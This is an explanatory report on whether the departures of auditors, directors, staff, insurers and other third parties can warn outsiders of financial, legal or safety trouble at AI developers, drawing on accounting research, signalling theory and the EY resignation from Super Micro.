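# Third-party exits as early warning signals of risky AI developers

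## What is a third-party exit, and why might it reveal hidden risk?

A third-party exit occurs when a person or organization with inside knowledge of a company ends its relationship with that company. For example, an auditor resigns, an insurer declines to renew a policy, a senior employee quits, a business partner walks away, or a rating agency withdraws its opinion of the company's debt. Investors and regulators watch these exits because whoever leaves has often seen things the public has not, and accounting researchers have measured how well auditors' departures predict trouble. A run of resignations has now raised the question of whether exits also predict trouble at AI developers, the companies that train advanced general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

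### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders know little about how developers build, safeguard and test their most advanced models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed expert review. They know least about models that companies use internally. Some of this secrecy is justified, since full disclosure would reveal trade secrets, but it leaves outsiders largely dependent on what developers tell them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues for more openness partly because published facts about internal use would give outsiders a record for checking later claims.

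AI companies do not seem to be becoming more open. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and found worse results than before. It also made several indicators stricter, which may explain part of the drop.

Selling shares to the public reveals more about a developer's finances than about its safety practices. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its prospectus runs to some 240,000 words, about 30% of them on risk, but Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that it counts harms only as possible costs to shareholders. Anthropic does warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 risk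 factors include human extinction*, but readers can't learn from such a general warning how a particular model behaved in recent tests. OpenAI has delayed its own listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), and until then it has to disclose much less to the public, even about its finances.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the companies hold "substantial non-public information" about the limits of their systems, the adequacy of their safeguards and the level of risk. They added that the companies at the time had weak duties to share some of this information with governments and no duty to share any of it with civil society. Outsiders who lack this information can still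 watch what people with access to it do.

### Who leaves, and what it costs them

Five kinds of leaver matter, and they differ in what they see as much as in what they stand to lose.

| Leaver | What it can see | What leaving costs | What staying could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Ledgers, contracts, financial controls, management's explanations | Fees, and perhaps goodwill with other clients | Lawsuits and penalties for approving false accounts |
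| Insurer | Answers on the application, past claims, sometimes a security review | Premiums | Paying the claims |
| Key staff | Unreleased models, test results, internal disputes | Salary, unvested shares, influence from within | Reputation, and a share of the responsibility |
| Partner or evaluator | The product, contract or model on which the two work together | Revenue or access, and the trouble of finding a replacement | Losses if the developer fails; embarrassment for having vouched for it |
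| Rating agency | Financial plans that the company shares in confidence | Fees, usually from the company it rates | Credibility, if the company defaults on a good rating |

An auditor can demand documents, but they concern the developer's finances, and an insurer mostly knows what the developer wrote on its application. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that one insurer, or the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). An insurer could therefore drop a developer without having learned anything bad about it. Rating agencies were barely involved with AI developers by autumn 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026) reported that September that bankers were pressing for both companies to quickly win investment-grade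 ratings, which mark a borrower as fairly safe. Partners include evaluators, the outside bodies that test a developer's models or safety practices.

Staff are insiders, so "third party" fits them badly, but they belong on the list because leaving changes what they can say and what they risk by saying it. Only one of the five signatories of the 2024 letter who still worked at the company they were writing about gave a name, compared with six of the eight who had left. Thirteen people is a tiny sample, and people who sign such letters are hardly typical, but the difference is in the direction one would expect when critics can no longer lose their jobs. Former staff are still not free to talk. Confidentiality agreements continue to apply after they leave, and the signatories noted that whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal acts, while no law yet covered many of the risks that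 worried them. In a joint letter opposing a federal override of state AI laws, Transparency International U.S. (2025) said that insiders are essential to exposing AI harms and face enormous barriers.

### Costly signals and cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk when it costs nothing to send, doesn't bind the sender and can't be checked. A developer's published ethical principles come close to this. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) points out that the people who draft such principles may be sincere and the principles may still be useless for predicting what the company will do.

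A costly signal can carry information that cheap talk cannot. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) summarizes the classic argument for this, which the economist Michael Spence made in 1973. An employer cannot observe how able job applicants are, so it offers a high wage to anyone with a certain level of education and a low wage to everyone else. If reaching that level is sufficiently harder for less able people, only the more able applicants will do it. If a diploma were equally hard for everyone to earn, it would reveal nothing about ability, however hard it was.

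The same reasoning applies to exits. Let F be what an auditor gives up by resigning. An auditor that stays faces expected losses from lawsuits and penalties of S if the client is sound and T if the client's books are false.

- If S < F < T, the auditor keeps sound clients and leaves troubled ones, and a resignation is strong evidence of trouble.
- If F is smaller than both S and T, the auditor leaves either way, and the resignation reveals nothing.
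- If F is larger than both, the auditor stays whatever it finds, and its continued presence should reassure nobody.

This holds only if the auditor can tell the two kinds of client apart. An insurer that can't judge a developer's safety can't signal anything about it by leaving, however much premium it gives up.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed the letter, put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by declining to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which a person promises not to criticise a former employer. This account comes from *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. Someone with no worries about OpenAI would have had little reason to take that risk, so it is good evidence that his worry was sincere. It cannot settle whether the worry was correct, because it reveals only what he believed.

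The reasons people give for leaving need the same scrutiny, because someone who quits has to give up a job but can easily say it was to spend more time with family.

### Exit and voice

The standard terms come from a 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman. Someone unhappy with an organisation can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain in the hope of changing it, which he called voice. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, an article that revisits the book, Hirschman (1980) concluded that he had understated the value of voice. He wrote that voice provides "rich and detailed" information, compared with the "bareness and blankness of silent exit".

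Silent exit can even hide dissatisfaction. Hirschman's example is a market in which dissatisfied customers keep switching between equally poor suppliers, so each supplier gains customers as fast as it loses them and notices no problem. The same could happen when researchers move among a handful of AI developers. Each company would see ordinary turnover, even if worry about the whole industry caused many of the moves.

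Hirschman also expected people's response to a bad product to depend on what is wrong with it. Buyers would switch brands over an ugly car but protest about a dangerous one, because speaking up about a public hazard feels worthwhile in itself. If that holds for AI, people who leave over unsafe systems should usually say so, and a safety researcher who leaves silently more likely left for an ordinary reason. This inference fails if a contract forbids the researcher from speaking, so outsiders need to know the terms of a departure before drawing conclusions from silence.

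Exit is harder in some relationships than in others, and Hirschman came to think he had been too quick to assume it was easy. A firm that has spent time and money teaching a specialised supplier its needs must do so again with the next one, so it has good reason to complain before it leaves. If it does leave, it has probably already complained and given up, so its departure is more informative than a casual customer's.

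William Saunders used exit and voice together. In written testimony to a US Senate committee, Saunders (2024) explained that he had resigned from OpenAI because he "lost faith" that AI companies would, on their own, make responsible decisions about artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work). Nobody could have told from the resignation alone whether the problem was the company's safety, its finances or something else.

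### Foresight, cause or coincidence

Suppose a developer's head of security leaves in March, and in September the public learns that hackers have stolen one of its models. The head of security may have known the defences were weak and wanted to leave before they failed. The defences may instead have failed because nobody competent took over. Or the head of security may have left for a better job, and the theft would have happened anyway.

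An exit can signal trouble because the third party foresaw a problem or because its departure causes one, and the two cases call for different responses. If the third party foresaw a weakness, a quick replacement does not remove that weakness. If the exit itself does the damage, a good replacement may prevent it. Publicity also matters more in the second case. When an insurer drops a sound company, for example, lenders may become alarmed and refuse credit, which causes the difficulty they feared. In AI safety, an exit can plausibly cause harm when the people who leave are the ones who would have caught the fault.

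The first explanation to rule out is that trouble followed an exit by coincidence. Researchers try to do this by looking for surprise exits, which routine causes such as retirement, contract expiry or poor past results do not explain. This excludes many unrelated exits, but it does not show whether the third party left because it foresaw trouble or caused the trouble by leaving, since both kinds of exit come as a surprise.

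### Trouble of which kind?

An exit may warn of financial failure, where the developer cannot pay its debts or raise the money it needs. It may also warn of legal liability, where courts or regulators make the developer pay or stop what it is doing, or of unsafe AI systems, whose misuse, malfunction or escape from human control does serious harm. A developer can be at high risk of one of these and low risk of another.

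Judging even an AI developer's finances takes specialist knowledge, as Anthropic's accounts show. The company reported a net loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, traced the loss to a rise in the company's own value, which forced it to revalue notes it had issued to investors. He found a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion and $131 billion on hand. He also put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which is a better reason than the loss for an auditor or rating agency to ask hard questions. These figures don't indicate whether Anthropic's models are safe.

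Some harms don't appear in an AI developer's accounts because they cost it nothing unless somebody sues or a regulator steps in. Chakravorti's register of 103 AI risks includes cases such as a Kenyan worker who had the traumatic job of labelling toxic content and a Polish doctor whose skills eroded through reliance on an algorithm. Neither the developer's auditor nor its liability insurer has much reason to look for such harms, and staff and evaluators are better placed to notice them.

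Financial and safety risks increase each other. Anthropic warned its investors that a severe AI incident would bring lawsuits, regulatory costs and lost customers, and that holding back a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position. This competitive pressure gives a developer short of money a motive to test less. So an auditor's exit may be weak evidence that a developer's systems are unsafe.

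### Odds, false alarms and lead time

How far an exit should change anyone's mind depends on how common trouble is to begin with. The base rate is how often the bad outcome happens to comparable companies, whether or not anyone leaves. The likelihood ratio is how much more often an exit occurs before trouble than when no trouble follows; a ratio of 1 means the exit tells nothing. Bayes' rule, written in odds, combines them:

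new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds here are the chance of trouble divided by the chance of no trouble, and the prior odds come from the base rate.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, 100 get into financial trouble within two years, so the base rate is 10% and the prior odds are 1 to 9. Auditors resign from 30 of the 100 troubled companies and 90 of the 900 sound ones. These resignation rates of 30% and 10% give a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. Equivalently, 30 of the 120 companies that lost their auditor got into trouble. The other 90 resignations are false positives, exits that no trouble follows. A resignation therefore raises the estimated risk from 10% to 25%, but three out of four resignations are still false alarms.

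With a base rate of 1% and the same ratio of 3, the probability of trouble after a resignation would be only about 3%. An auditor staying is also evidence, though weaker. Of the 880 companies that kept their auditor, 70 got into trouble, so an auditor who stays lowers the estimate from 10% to about 8%. The formula works the same way whether the leavers foresaw the trouble or caused it, since both raise the ratio. Departures unrelated to trouble move the ratio back towards 1.

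A high ratio is of little use if the warning comes late. Lead time is the time between outsiders learning of an exit and the trouble becoming public. It depends on how early the third party foresees the trouble and on how soon its exit is disclosed. A listed US company must file a notice within days of losing its auditor or a director, while a private company can often keep the loss quiet for months. If the resignation and the scandal become public at the same time, the lead time is zero, however early the auditor left.

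## What does an auditor's resignation reveal?

Researchers know more about departing auditors than about any other third party that leaves a company. US listed companies must report every change of auditor, so accounting researchers have compared thousands of these reports with what happened to the companies. Nearly all of this evidence concerns financial trouble, meaning false accounts, weak controls or bankruptcy. A little concerns legal trouble, and none concerns unsafe products.

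### What an auditor sees and why it resigns

An auditor gives an opinion each year on whether a company's accounts are fair. Its staff test samples of transactions, read contracts and check the controls that should catch errors and theft. They can't check everything, so they also rely on managers' written assurances. An auditor that stops believing those assurances can't complete the audit.

Many arguments between auditors and clients are about estimates, such as how much of its lending a bank will never get back. Auditors know about these disputes, but outsiders seldom do. *Determinants and consequences of auditor switching during fiscal year-end audit fieldwork* (Kim, Mande and Son, 2023) describes one at Suffolk Bancorp, which dismissed its auditor in January 2012, after its financial year had ended but before the auditor had issued a report. Suffolk admitted that the two had disagreed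 about part of its allowance for loan losses but denied that this was why it had dismissed the auditor.

Shu (2000), in *Auditor resignations*, tested whether auditors quit because they fear lawsuits or because they fit poorly with a client, as might happen when a large audit firm decides to concentrate on large clients. Auditors resigned more often when a client's legal exposure had grown, and also when the fit was poor. Poor fit seemed to result from changes at the auditor rather than at the client, so such a resignation reveals little about the client. Shu also found that share prices fell when auditors resigned, by an amount that varied with the risk of litigation.

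*Auditor Changes and Stock Price Crashes*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, finds that the Big 4 audit firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) tend to resign from clients whose shares are at high risk of a crash. These high-risk companies are also more likely to dismiss a Big 4 auditor than a smaller one, so crash risk can lead to either a resignation or a dismissal.

Sometimes an auditor leaves because the auditor itself is at fault. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, issued an order against the audit firm BF Borgers that affected many of its clients. According to the legal website Securities Lawyer 101, each listed client had to file a notice when Borgers resigned or was dismissed. Those notices were evidence about Borgers, and readers could learn almost nothing about the clients from them.

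### What the company must report

According to *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, a guide by the law firm Cooley, companies must report a change of auditor under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K within four business days, whether the auditor resigned, was dismissed or refused to stand for reappointment. They cannot wait for the annual report. Sidley, another law firm, infers from SEC guidance on departing directors that the four days start when the company receives notice of the resignation, even if the notice is not in writing. That guidance leaves room to argue over whether a conversation was notice of a decision or only a discussion of one.

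Before the SEC changed the rule in the 1970s, a company had to report only when it hired a new auditor, so one that had lost its auditor could delay reporting the loss by delaying the search for a replacement. *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* (2018), an accounting paper held by the University of Hawaii, describes this history.

The company must also disclose certain disagreements with the departing auditor from its two latest financial years and the months since. These must concern accounting, financial disclosure or the scope of the audit, and be serious enough that the auditor would have mentioned them in its report had the two not settled them. A separate list of "reportable events" includes an auditor's warning that it can no longer rely on what managers tell it. The company must then ask the former auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees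 with the company's account. If the auditor declines, the company should disclose that too, according to guidance from the SEC (2008).

A filing can meet all these requirements without showing why the auditor left, as happened at Abakan, a small US company. Skoda Minotti resigned as its auditor on June 22, 2015, having raised doubts in earlier reports about whether Abakan would stay in business. Abakan reported no disagreements and no reportable events, attached a letter from Skoda dated four days after the resignation, and named a new auditor on July 23.

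The words "resigned" and "dismissed" are unreliable, because the company chooses which to use. A company may dismiss its auditor because it expects the auditor to resign, or because it wants a more lenient opinion. But an auditor on good terms with its client may resign with plenty of notice so that the client can find a replacement.

### How share prices respond

Investors treat resignations as bad news and most other changes of auditor as routine. A 1997 study by Wells and Loudder found that share prices fell after resignations but not after auditor changes in general. Lynch's 2008 doctoral thesis at Rutgers University separated the cases further by whether a company announces the old auditor's exit and the new auditor's name in a single filing, or reports the loss first and names a successor in a second filing days or weeks later.

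Share prices did not react significantly when a company reported its auditor's exit and named a successor in a single filing. When the company had no successor to name, its shares fell 2.28% on average on the day of the first filing, after adjusting for market movements, and recovered only slightly when it named one. The fall was 2.86% when the company called the exit a resignation, 2.04% when the auditor had declined to stand for reappointment, and 1.06% when the company called it a dismissal.

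A missing successor is informative because a company that plans to change auditors normally lines up the next one first. The gap suggests that the exit took the company by surprise, or that other auditors were reluctant to take the job. *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* sorted 3,186 auditor changes from 2000 to 2016 by both features:

| What the company called the exit | Successor named at once | Successor named later |
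|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | 1,962 | 500 |
| Resignation | 291 | 433 |

Where the dates differed, the median gap was 14 days, and a quarter of the gaps were longer than 43 days.

The paper then compared companies on two standard scores. The Beneish M-score combines eight ratios from a company's accounts, such as the growth of unpaid customer bills relative to sales, to estimate whether managers have manipulated the figures. The Altman Z-score uses ratios such as profit to total assets to estimate the risk of bankruptcy. The paper concluded that companies looked worst on both scores when their auditor had resigned and had no successor.

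The result for manipulation is stronger than the one for bankruptcy. If one adds up the paper's coefficients, companies with both warning signs were about 14 percentage points more likely to have a suspicious M-score than companies that dismissed an auditor and named another at once. The same sum for bankruptcy risk is less than 3 points. But the manipulation result is only marginally significant, and the M-score is a crude measure that flagged 60% of the company-years in the full sample. Both scores also come from published accounts, so they show that auditors leave companies that already look bad, but they don't show that the auditors knew something the public did not.

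Share prices may also move before a resignation becomes public. Choi, Mande and Son (2019), in *How do investors react to auditor resignations?*, found that shares began to fall 60 days before a company announced a resignation and kept falling for at least 30 days afterwards. Investors may have noticed the same problems as the auditor, or the falling price may have driven the auditor away, since shareholders who have lost money are more likely to sue. Either way, part of the warning reached the market before the announcement, which shortens the useful lead time.

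### When the auditor leaves matters more than the stated reason

Most auditor changes are dismissals, and the reasons companies give for them are almost useless for forecasting. *Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study shows* (Roddel, 2021) describes a study of about 1,400 dismissals by Jeffrey Burks and Jennifer Stevens. Companies that disclosed disputes or other auditor concerns were no more likely to restate their accounts later. Burks thought companies disclosed such concerns too rarely and inconsistently for the disclosures to predict anything.

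The date of the dismissal did predict restatements. Companies almost always hire their auditor early in the financial year, so a company that fires it in the second half has changed its mind within months. Dismissals in the third or fourth quarter, or during the audit work after the year's end, raised the chance of a future restatement by roughly 40%, for example from 5% to 7%. According to Roddel (2017), in *Investors*, an earlier draft had put the effect higher, with the odds of a restatement doubling over two years.

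Dismissals later in the year also preceded more delistings (removals of a company's shares from the exchange) and more material weaknesses (serious flaws in financial controls). Earlier researchers had blamed the new auditor's difficulty in taking over so late. Burks and Stevens concluded instead that the cause was growing, undisclosed conflict between the company and its old auditor, according to the abstract reproduced in Marsh's *Burks Paper Accepted by JAPP*.

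Two other studies found the same pattern with different cut-off points. Kim and colleagues looked at companies that changed auditor after the year's end but before the audit report, about 10% of all switches between 2003 and 2017. These companies were more likely to announce a restatement in their first year with the new auditor and to receive a warning that they might not survive. Yet they disclosed fewer problems in their notices than companies that switched earlier. *Timing of auditor terminations and client firm risk* (Her, Howard and Son, 2019) compares planned changes, defined as those between the audit report and the shareholders' meeting, with abrupt changes at any other time. Abrupt exits were more often resignations, and the companies went on to have more control weaknesses, more delistings and worse business results.

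The stated reasons for an auditor's exit may be more informative when the auditor resigns than when the company dismisses it. Choi and colleagues found that, after a 2002 law tightened US financial reporting, investors reacted to the reportable events that companies disclosed when auditors resigned. This is compatible with the result for dismissals, because that study covered a different kind of exit and measured later restatements rather than share prices. Together, the studies suggest that an outsider should read the reasons for a resignation and mostly ignore the reasons for a dismissal.

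Regulators could get better explanations of auditor departures by asking for them. In 2010 the SEC wrote to Blue Wave Group to ask why it had fired its auditor. Blue Wave replied that its main contact there was "an associate still in school, not a seasoned professional" and that it had kept the auditor longer than it wanted to in order to meet a filing deadline. The reply gave far more detail than notices of auditor changes usually do, and it suggested an ordinary dispute over service.

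### How many auditor changes come before a restatement?

*Data Points* (2025), a staff analysis from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of auditors, contains the figures needed for a likelihood ratio. Between 2005 and 2024, about 3% of companies a year announced a Big R restatement, meaning that investors could no longer rely on the old accounts. On average, 29% of those companies had changed auditor in the year before the announcement, compared with an average of 11% across all companies.

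For 10,000 companies in an average year, these rates give the following numbers:

| | Changed auditor | Kept auditor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big R restatement | 87 | 213 | 300 |
| No Big R restatement | 1,013 | 8,687 | 9,700 |
| Total | 1,100 | 8,900 | 10,000 |

Among companies that restated, 29% had changed auditor, compared with 10.4% (1,013 of 9,700) of companies that did not restate. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.8, so a change of auditor raises the chance of a Big R restatement from 3% to about 8%. About 92 of every 100 changes are therefore false positives. Keeping the same auditor lowers the chance only slightly, to 2.4%.

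These figures pool resignations with dismissals, although resignations are probably the stronger signal. About 23% of the changes in the Hawaii paper were resignations, which would be roughly 250 of the 1,100 here. If the 850 dismissals carried no information, only the usual 3% of those companies would have restated. The resignations would then account for about 61 of the 87 restatements, so about 25% of resignations would be followed by a restatement and the other three in four would be false alarms. The true figure is probably lower than 25%, because late dismissals do carry information.

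The ratio also doesn't prove that the old auditor foresaw anything. A new auditor looks at the books afresh and may find an error the old one missed, in which case the change of auditor led to the discovery.

In other cases the company may have discovered the error first. A restatement sharply raises the odds that the auditor will resign, especially if fraud is involved, according to *Evidence on the association between financial restatements and auditor resignations*. Boards also sometimes dismiss the auditor after a restatement, which Hennes, Leone and Miller (2014) studied in *Determinants and Market Consequences of Auditor Dismissals after Accounting Restatements*. The PCAOB excluded most exits of this kind by counting only changes before the public announcement. But a company can know about an error for months before announcing it, so some of the 87 exits may have been responses to an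 error the company was already preparing to admit.

Weak companies lose auditors more often and also make more mistakes. In the Hawaii paper, a high risk of bankruptcy made a change of auditor about 3.5 percentage points more likely, and large companies changed auditors less often than small ones. An outsider who already knows that a company is small and short of cash has already counted part of this evidence, and should use a ratio below 2.8. Some false positives, though, may be companies whose mistakes nobody has found.

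### Ernst & Young and Super Micro

Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) builds servers that run AI models. In 2020 it paid $17.5 million to settle an SEC investigation into its accounting, without admitting or denying the allegations, according to Capital Brief. In March 2023 it hired Ernst & Young (EY) to audit the year ending June 2024. EY never completed that first audit, according to TipRanks.

In late July 2024 EY told the audit committee of Super Micro's board that it was worried about governance, transparency and financial controls. The board appointed a new director, Susie Giordano, as the sole member of a special committee to investigate. EY received her interim findings on October 2 and resigned on October 24. Super Micro disclosed the resignation on October 30, the last day the rules allowed, and its shares fell by a third, according to the Associated Press article *Super Micro Computer's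 shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits*.

EY wrote that it could no longer "rely on management's and the Audit Committee's representations" and refused to be associated with Super Micro's financial statements, according to Intelligize's *Split with EY the Latest Bad News for Super Micro*, which quotes the letter. The wording closely follows the SEC's list of reportable events, so EY was making a formal accusation. Super Micro named BDO as its new auditor on November 18, 25 days after EY's letter (Supermicro, 2024). The exit therefore belonged to the worst group in the Hawaii paper, resignations with no successor ready.

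A special committee at Super Micro Computer found no evidence of misconduct by managers or directors and judged that the facts did not support EY's conclusions or its resignation, according to the company's *Form 8-K* (2024) of December 2. The committee's lawyers spent more than 9,000 hours on the case and interviewed 68 people. They examined 52 sales and found no reason to dispute how the company had booked them. The company did not expect to restate its accounts.

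The committee did find lapses. Super Micro had rehired nine people who had left after an earlier accounting inquiry, and it had not always told its auditor promptly. In June 2024 it agreed to a consulting contract with a former chief financial officer who had also left after that inquiry, without first informing EY. The committee saw no bad faith in this, but it recommended a new chief financial officer and a separate head of compliance. If EY learned of the contract on its own, it would have had some reason to wonder what else managers were leaving out. The committee also answered to the board whose conduct was in question, while EY lost a client by resigning.

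The review also cleared 11 export transactions that EY had picked out, and found no evidence that anyone at Super Micro had tried to evade export controls. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and director of the company, and two other people with conspiring to send its servers to China without a licence. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that a Southeast Asian company had bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 as part of the scheme. The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to fool Super Micro's compliance team.

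Liaw pleaded not guilty (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). Another defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), the indictment alleges that the scheme began around October 2023, during the year that EY was auditing. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself.

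The inquiries have continued. Taiwan charged nine people over server exports in August 2026, two of them from Super Micro, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). By November investigators in Manhattan were asking how more of Super Micro's hardware had reached China. The company said that Megaspeed, the firm at the centre of that inquiry, had never been its customer, Duprey (2026) reported in *Super Micro Gets Swept Up in Spreading Nvidia Scandal*. In December the chipmaker Nvidia delayed its quarterly report and disclosed an investigation into a former executive's ties to Super Micro, according to Bramwell (2026) in *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Report, Discloses Probe of Former Executive's Supermicro Ties*.

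Whether EY's exit was a good warning depends on the kind of trouble it is meant to predict. It looks like a false positive for a Big R restatement, because a second internal investigation, which Supermicro (2026) announced in August, found no evidence that the company's past accounts were unreliable. The investigation also found no evidence that any current senior manager had known of the alleged scheme. But criminal charges followed nearly 17 months after EY left, so as a warning of legal trouble the exit had a long lead time.

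EY probably did not foresee those charges. Super Micro has not identified the 11 export transactions, so outsiders can't tell whether any belonged to the alleged scheme. EY claimed that it could not trust what managers told it, and a company whose managers can't be trusted may have problems in areas its auditor never checked. But Super Micro is well known partly because so much went wrong afterwards, so its case can't show how often such suspicions prove right.

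### Would an auditor notice unsafe AI?

Harms appear in an AI developer's accounts only when they cost it money, so a financial auditor would usually notice an unsafe model late. An auditor may see little before then, as with Super Micro, where a server earns the same revenue whether it ends up in Singapore or, illegally, in China. By the time a lawsuit or a regulator's ban made the auditor look more closely, outsiders might well know about the problem too.

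Even an auditor that came across an alarming test result would struggle to judge it, because accountants are not trained to evaluate AI models. The auditor would also have no obvious place to report the result. A dispute over whether a model was safe to release isn't a disagreement about accounting, disclosure or audit scope, unless the developer left a serious cost or risk out of its financial statements.

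The most plausible link between an auditor's resignation and safety is the managers' honesty. If an auditor resigns because it no longer believes the managers, outsiders have a reason to doubt the developer's account of its safety tests as well. Nobody has measured how strong this evidence is. The ratio of 2.8 applies to restatements by listed companies in general, so using it to forecast accidents or misuse would be guesswork.

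For some developers, the public might never learn that the auditor resigned. Item 4.01 now covers Anthropic but not OpenAI, which is still private. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose auditor examines the whole group, and AI models are one of its many businesses.

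## Do companies get into trouble after directors and executives leave?

Directors see parts of a company that its auditor may never look at, because they approve mergers, choose the chief executive and hear about disputes that don't reach the accounts. But they also leave often, mostly for ordinary reasons, so any study of their exits has to exclude the ordinary ones first. *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2015; published in an academic finance journal in 2017) is the most thorough attempt to do this. It covers financial trouble and shareholder lawsuits, not unsafe products.

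### Separating surprises from routine departures

Fahlenbrach and colleagues tracked independent directors, board members who don't work for the company and have no other ties to it, at 2,282 US companies from 1999 to 2010. They compared each company's successive proxy statements, the documents sent to shareholders before an annual meeting, and counted a director as gone when the name disappeared. They found 7,154 departures. In a typical year, 7.5% of independent directors left, and 37% of companies lost at least one.

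They then estimated which departures were predictable, using a Cox model, which measures how much each characteristic raises or lowers the chance that a sitting director will leave in a given year. Being 70 or older had the largest effect, roughly tripling the chance. Missing more than a quarter of the meetings doubled it, and joining another company's board raised it by about a fifth. Directors also left more often after the chief executive had left, or when profits and share prices had been poor.

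For each year, the model estimates the probability that each director will stay one more year. Fahlenbrach and colleagues called a departure a surprise if that probability was above 75%. About 30% of departures met this test. The model needs to include past performance because shareholders may push directors out after bad results. Otherwise, those directors would look like ones who left because they foresaw worse to come.

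The 75% cutoff is arbitrary, as the researchers admit. Moving it to 50% or 80% changed the number of surprise departures a good deal but hardly changed the results. A cruder test, which counted every departure before age 70 as a surprise, put 56% of departures in that group and gave an effect about half as large.

In *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?*, a digest of the study for investment analysts, Gocek (2017) objected that this method relies heavily on the model when the researchers could have interviewed former directors or read later press reports. The objection is fair, because a director who resigned to care for a sick parent would count as a surprise. Each such case makes the measured signal weaker than the signal from directors who were worried.

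Outsiders without a statistical model can look at when a director leaves. According to *Jumping off the Sinking Ship*, an article from the Chinese business school CEIBS, independent directors of listed Chinese companies who resign mid-term or leave after only one term often do so before the company gets into trouble.

### What happened in the following year

Fahlenbrach and colleagues found that surprise departures predicted every bad event they looked for, while departures in general predicted none of them. The events were restatements involving intentional misstatement or fraud, class action lawsuits alleging securities fraud, unusually bad monthly share returns, and mergers that investors disliked. The table below adds the estimated effect of a surprise departure to the average rate of each event and converts the result into a likelihood ratio.

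| Event within 12 months | Average rate | Rate after a surprise departure | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional restatement | 1.57% | 1.97% | 1.26 |
| Securities fraud lawsuit | 3.78% | 4.68% | 1.25 |
| Extreme fall in share price | 13.8% | 15.1% | 1.11 |
| Any bad event, including a poor merger | 18.8% | 21.9% | 1.21 |

The ratios are slightly too high, because the average rates already include companies that had a surprise departure.

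A director's surprise departure is only weak evidence of trouble at any one company. Of 100 companies that lose a director by surprise, about 22 have a bad event within a year, and about 19 would have had one anyway. Intentional restatements become about a quarter more likely, but the rise is only 0.4 points on a base of 1.57%, so 98 of the 100 departures are false positives. A forecaster who thought a company had a 10% chance of serious trouble should move to about 12% after a surprise departure.

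These ratios are well below the 2.8 for a change of auditor before a restatement, but the comparison favours auditor changes because the 2.8 is unadjusted. Fahlenbrach and colleagues adjusted for company size, past share returns, cash flow and other things an outsider can look up. Their ratios measure how much someone who has already read the accounts can learn from a departure.

Companies with surprise departures also earned their shareholders about 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a month less than companies that kept all their independent directors, after adjusting for common causes of differences in returns. Over the two years after the departure, their profitability fell by about 0.7 points more than that of similar companies. Expected departures were not followed by comparable underperformance.

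Fahlenbrach and colleagues found 361 departure announcements outside the financial crisis that had no other company news within five days. Shares fell by between 0.4% and 0.7% around the surprise departures, far less than they tend to fall when an auditor resigns. The companies' continued underperformance suggests that investors underreacted.

Trouble comes up to a year after a departure, and sometimes later. Fahlenbrach and colleagues dated each departure by the company's next proxy statement, but about half the companies had announced the departure days or months earlier.

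### Foresight or cause?

Fahlenbrach and colleagues tested whether directors foresee trouble or cause it by leaving, by looking at 124 independent directors who died in office. A death doesn't depend on what the director knew about the company, so trouble should follow deaths only if losing a director causes it.

The calculation first estimates how much a director's death raises the chance that the company records a surprise departure, which was about 19 percentage points. The increase is less than 100 points partly because many of the directors who died were old enough that the model already expected them to leave. The calculation then estimates the effect on bad events using only the surprise departures explained by deaths. That effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the researchers concluded that directors mostly leave because they anticipate bad news.

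The test is weaker than this conclusion suggests. It estimated an effect of 17.3 percentage points, compared with the ordinary estimate of 3.1, but the standard error was 16.9. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −16 to +50 points, which includes both no effect and an effect large enough to explain the whole pattern. Multiplying the results of the two steps (0.191 × 0.173) implies that companies where a director died had bad events about 3 points more often than otherwise similar companies. Among 124 deaths, that is about four cases, which could easily be chance.

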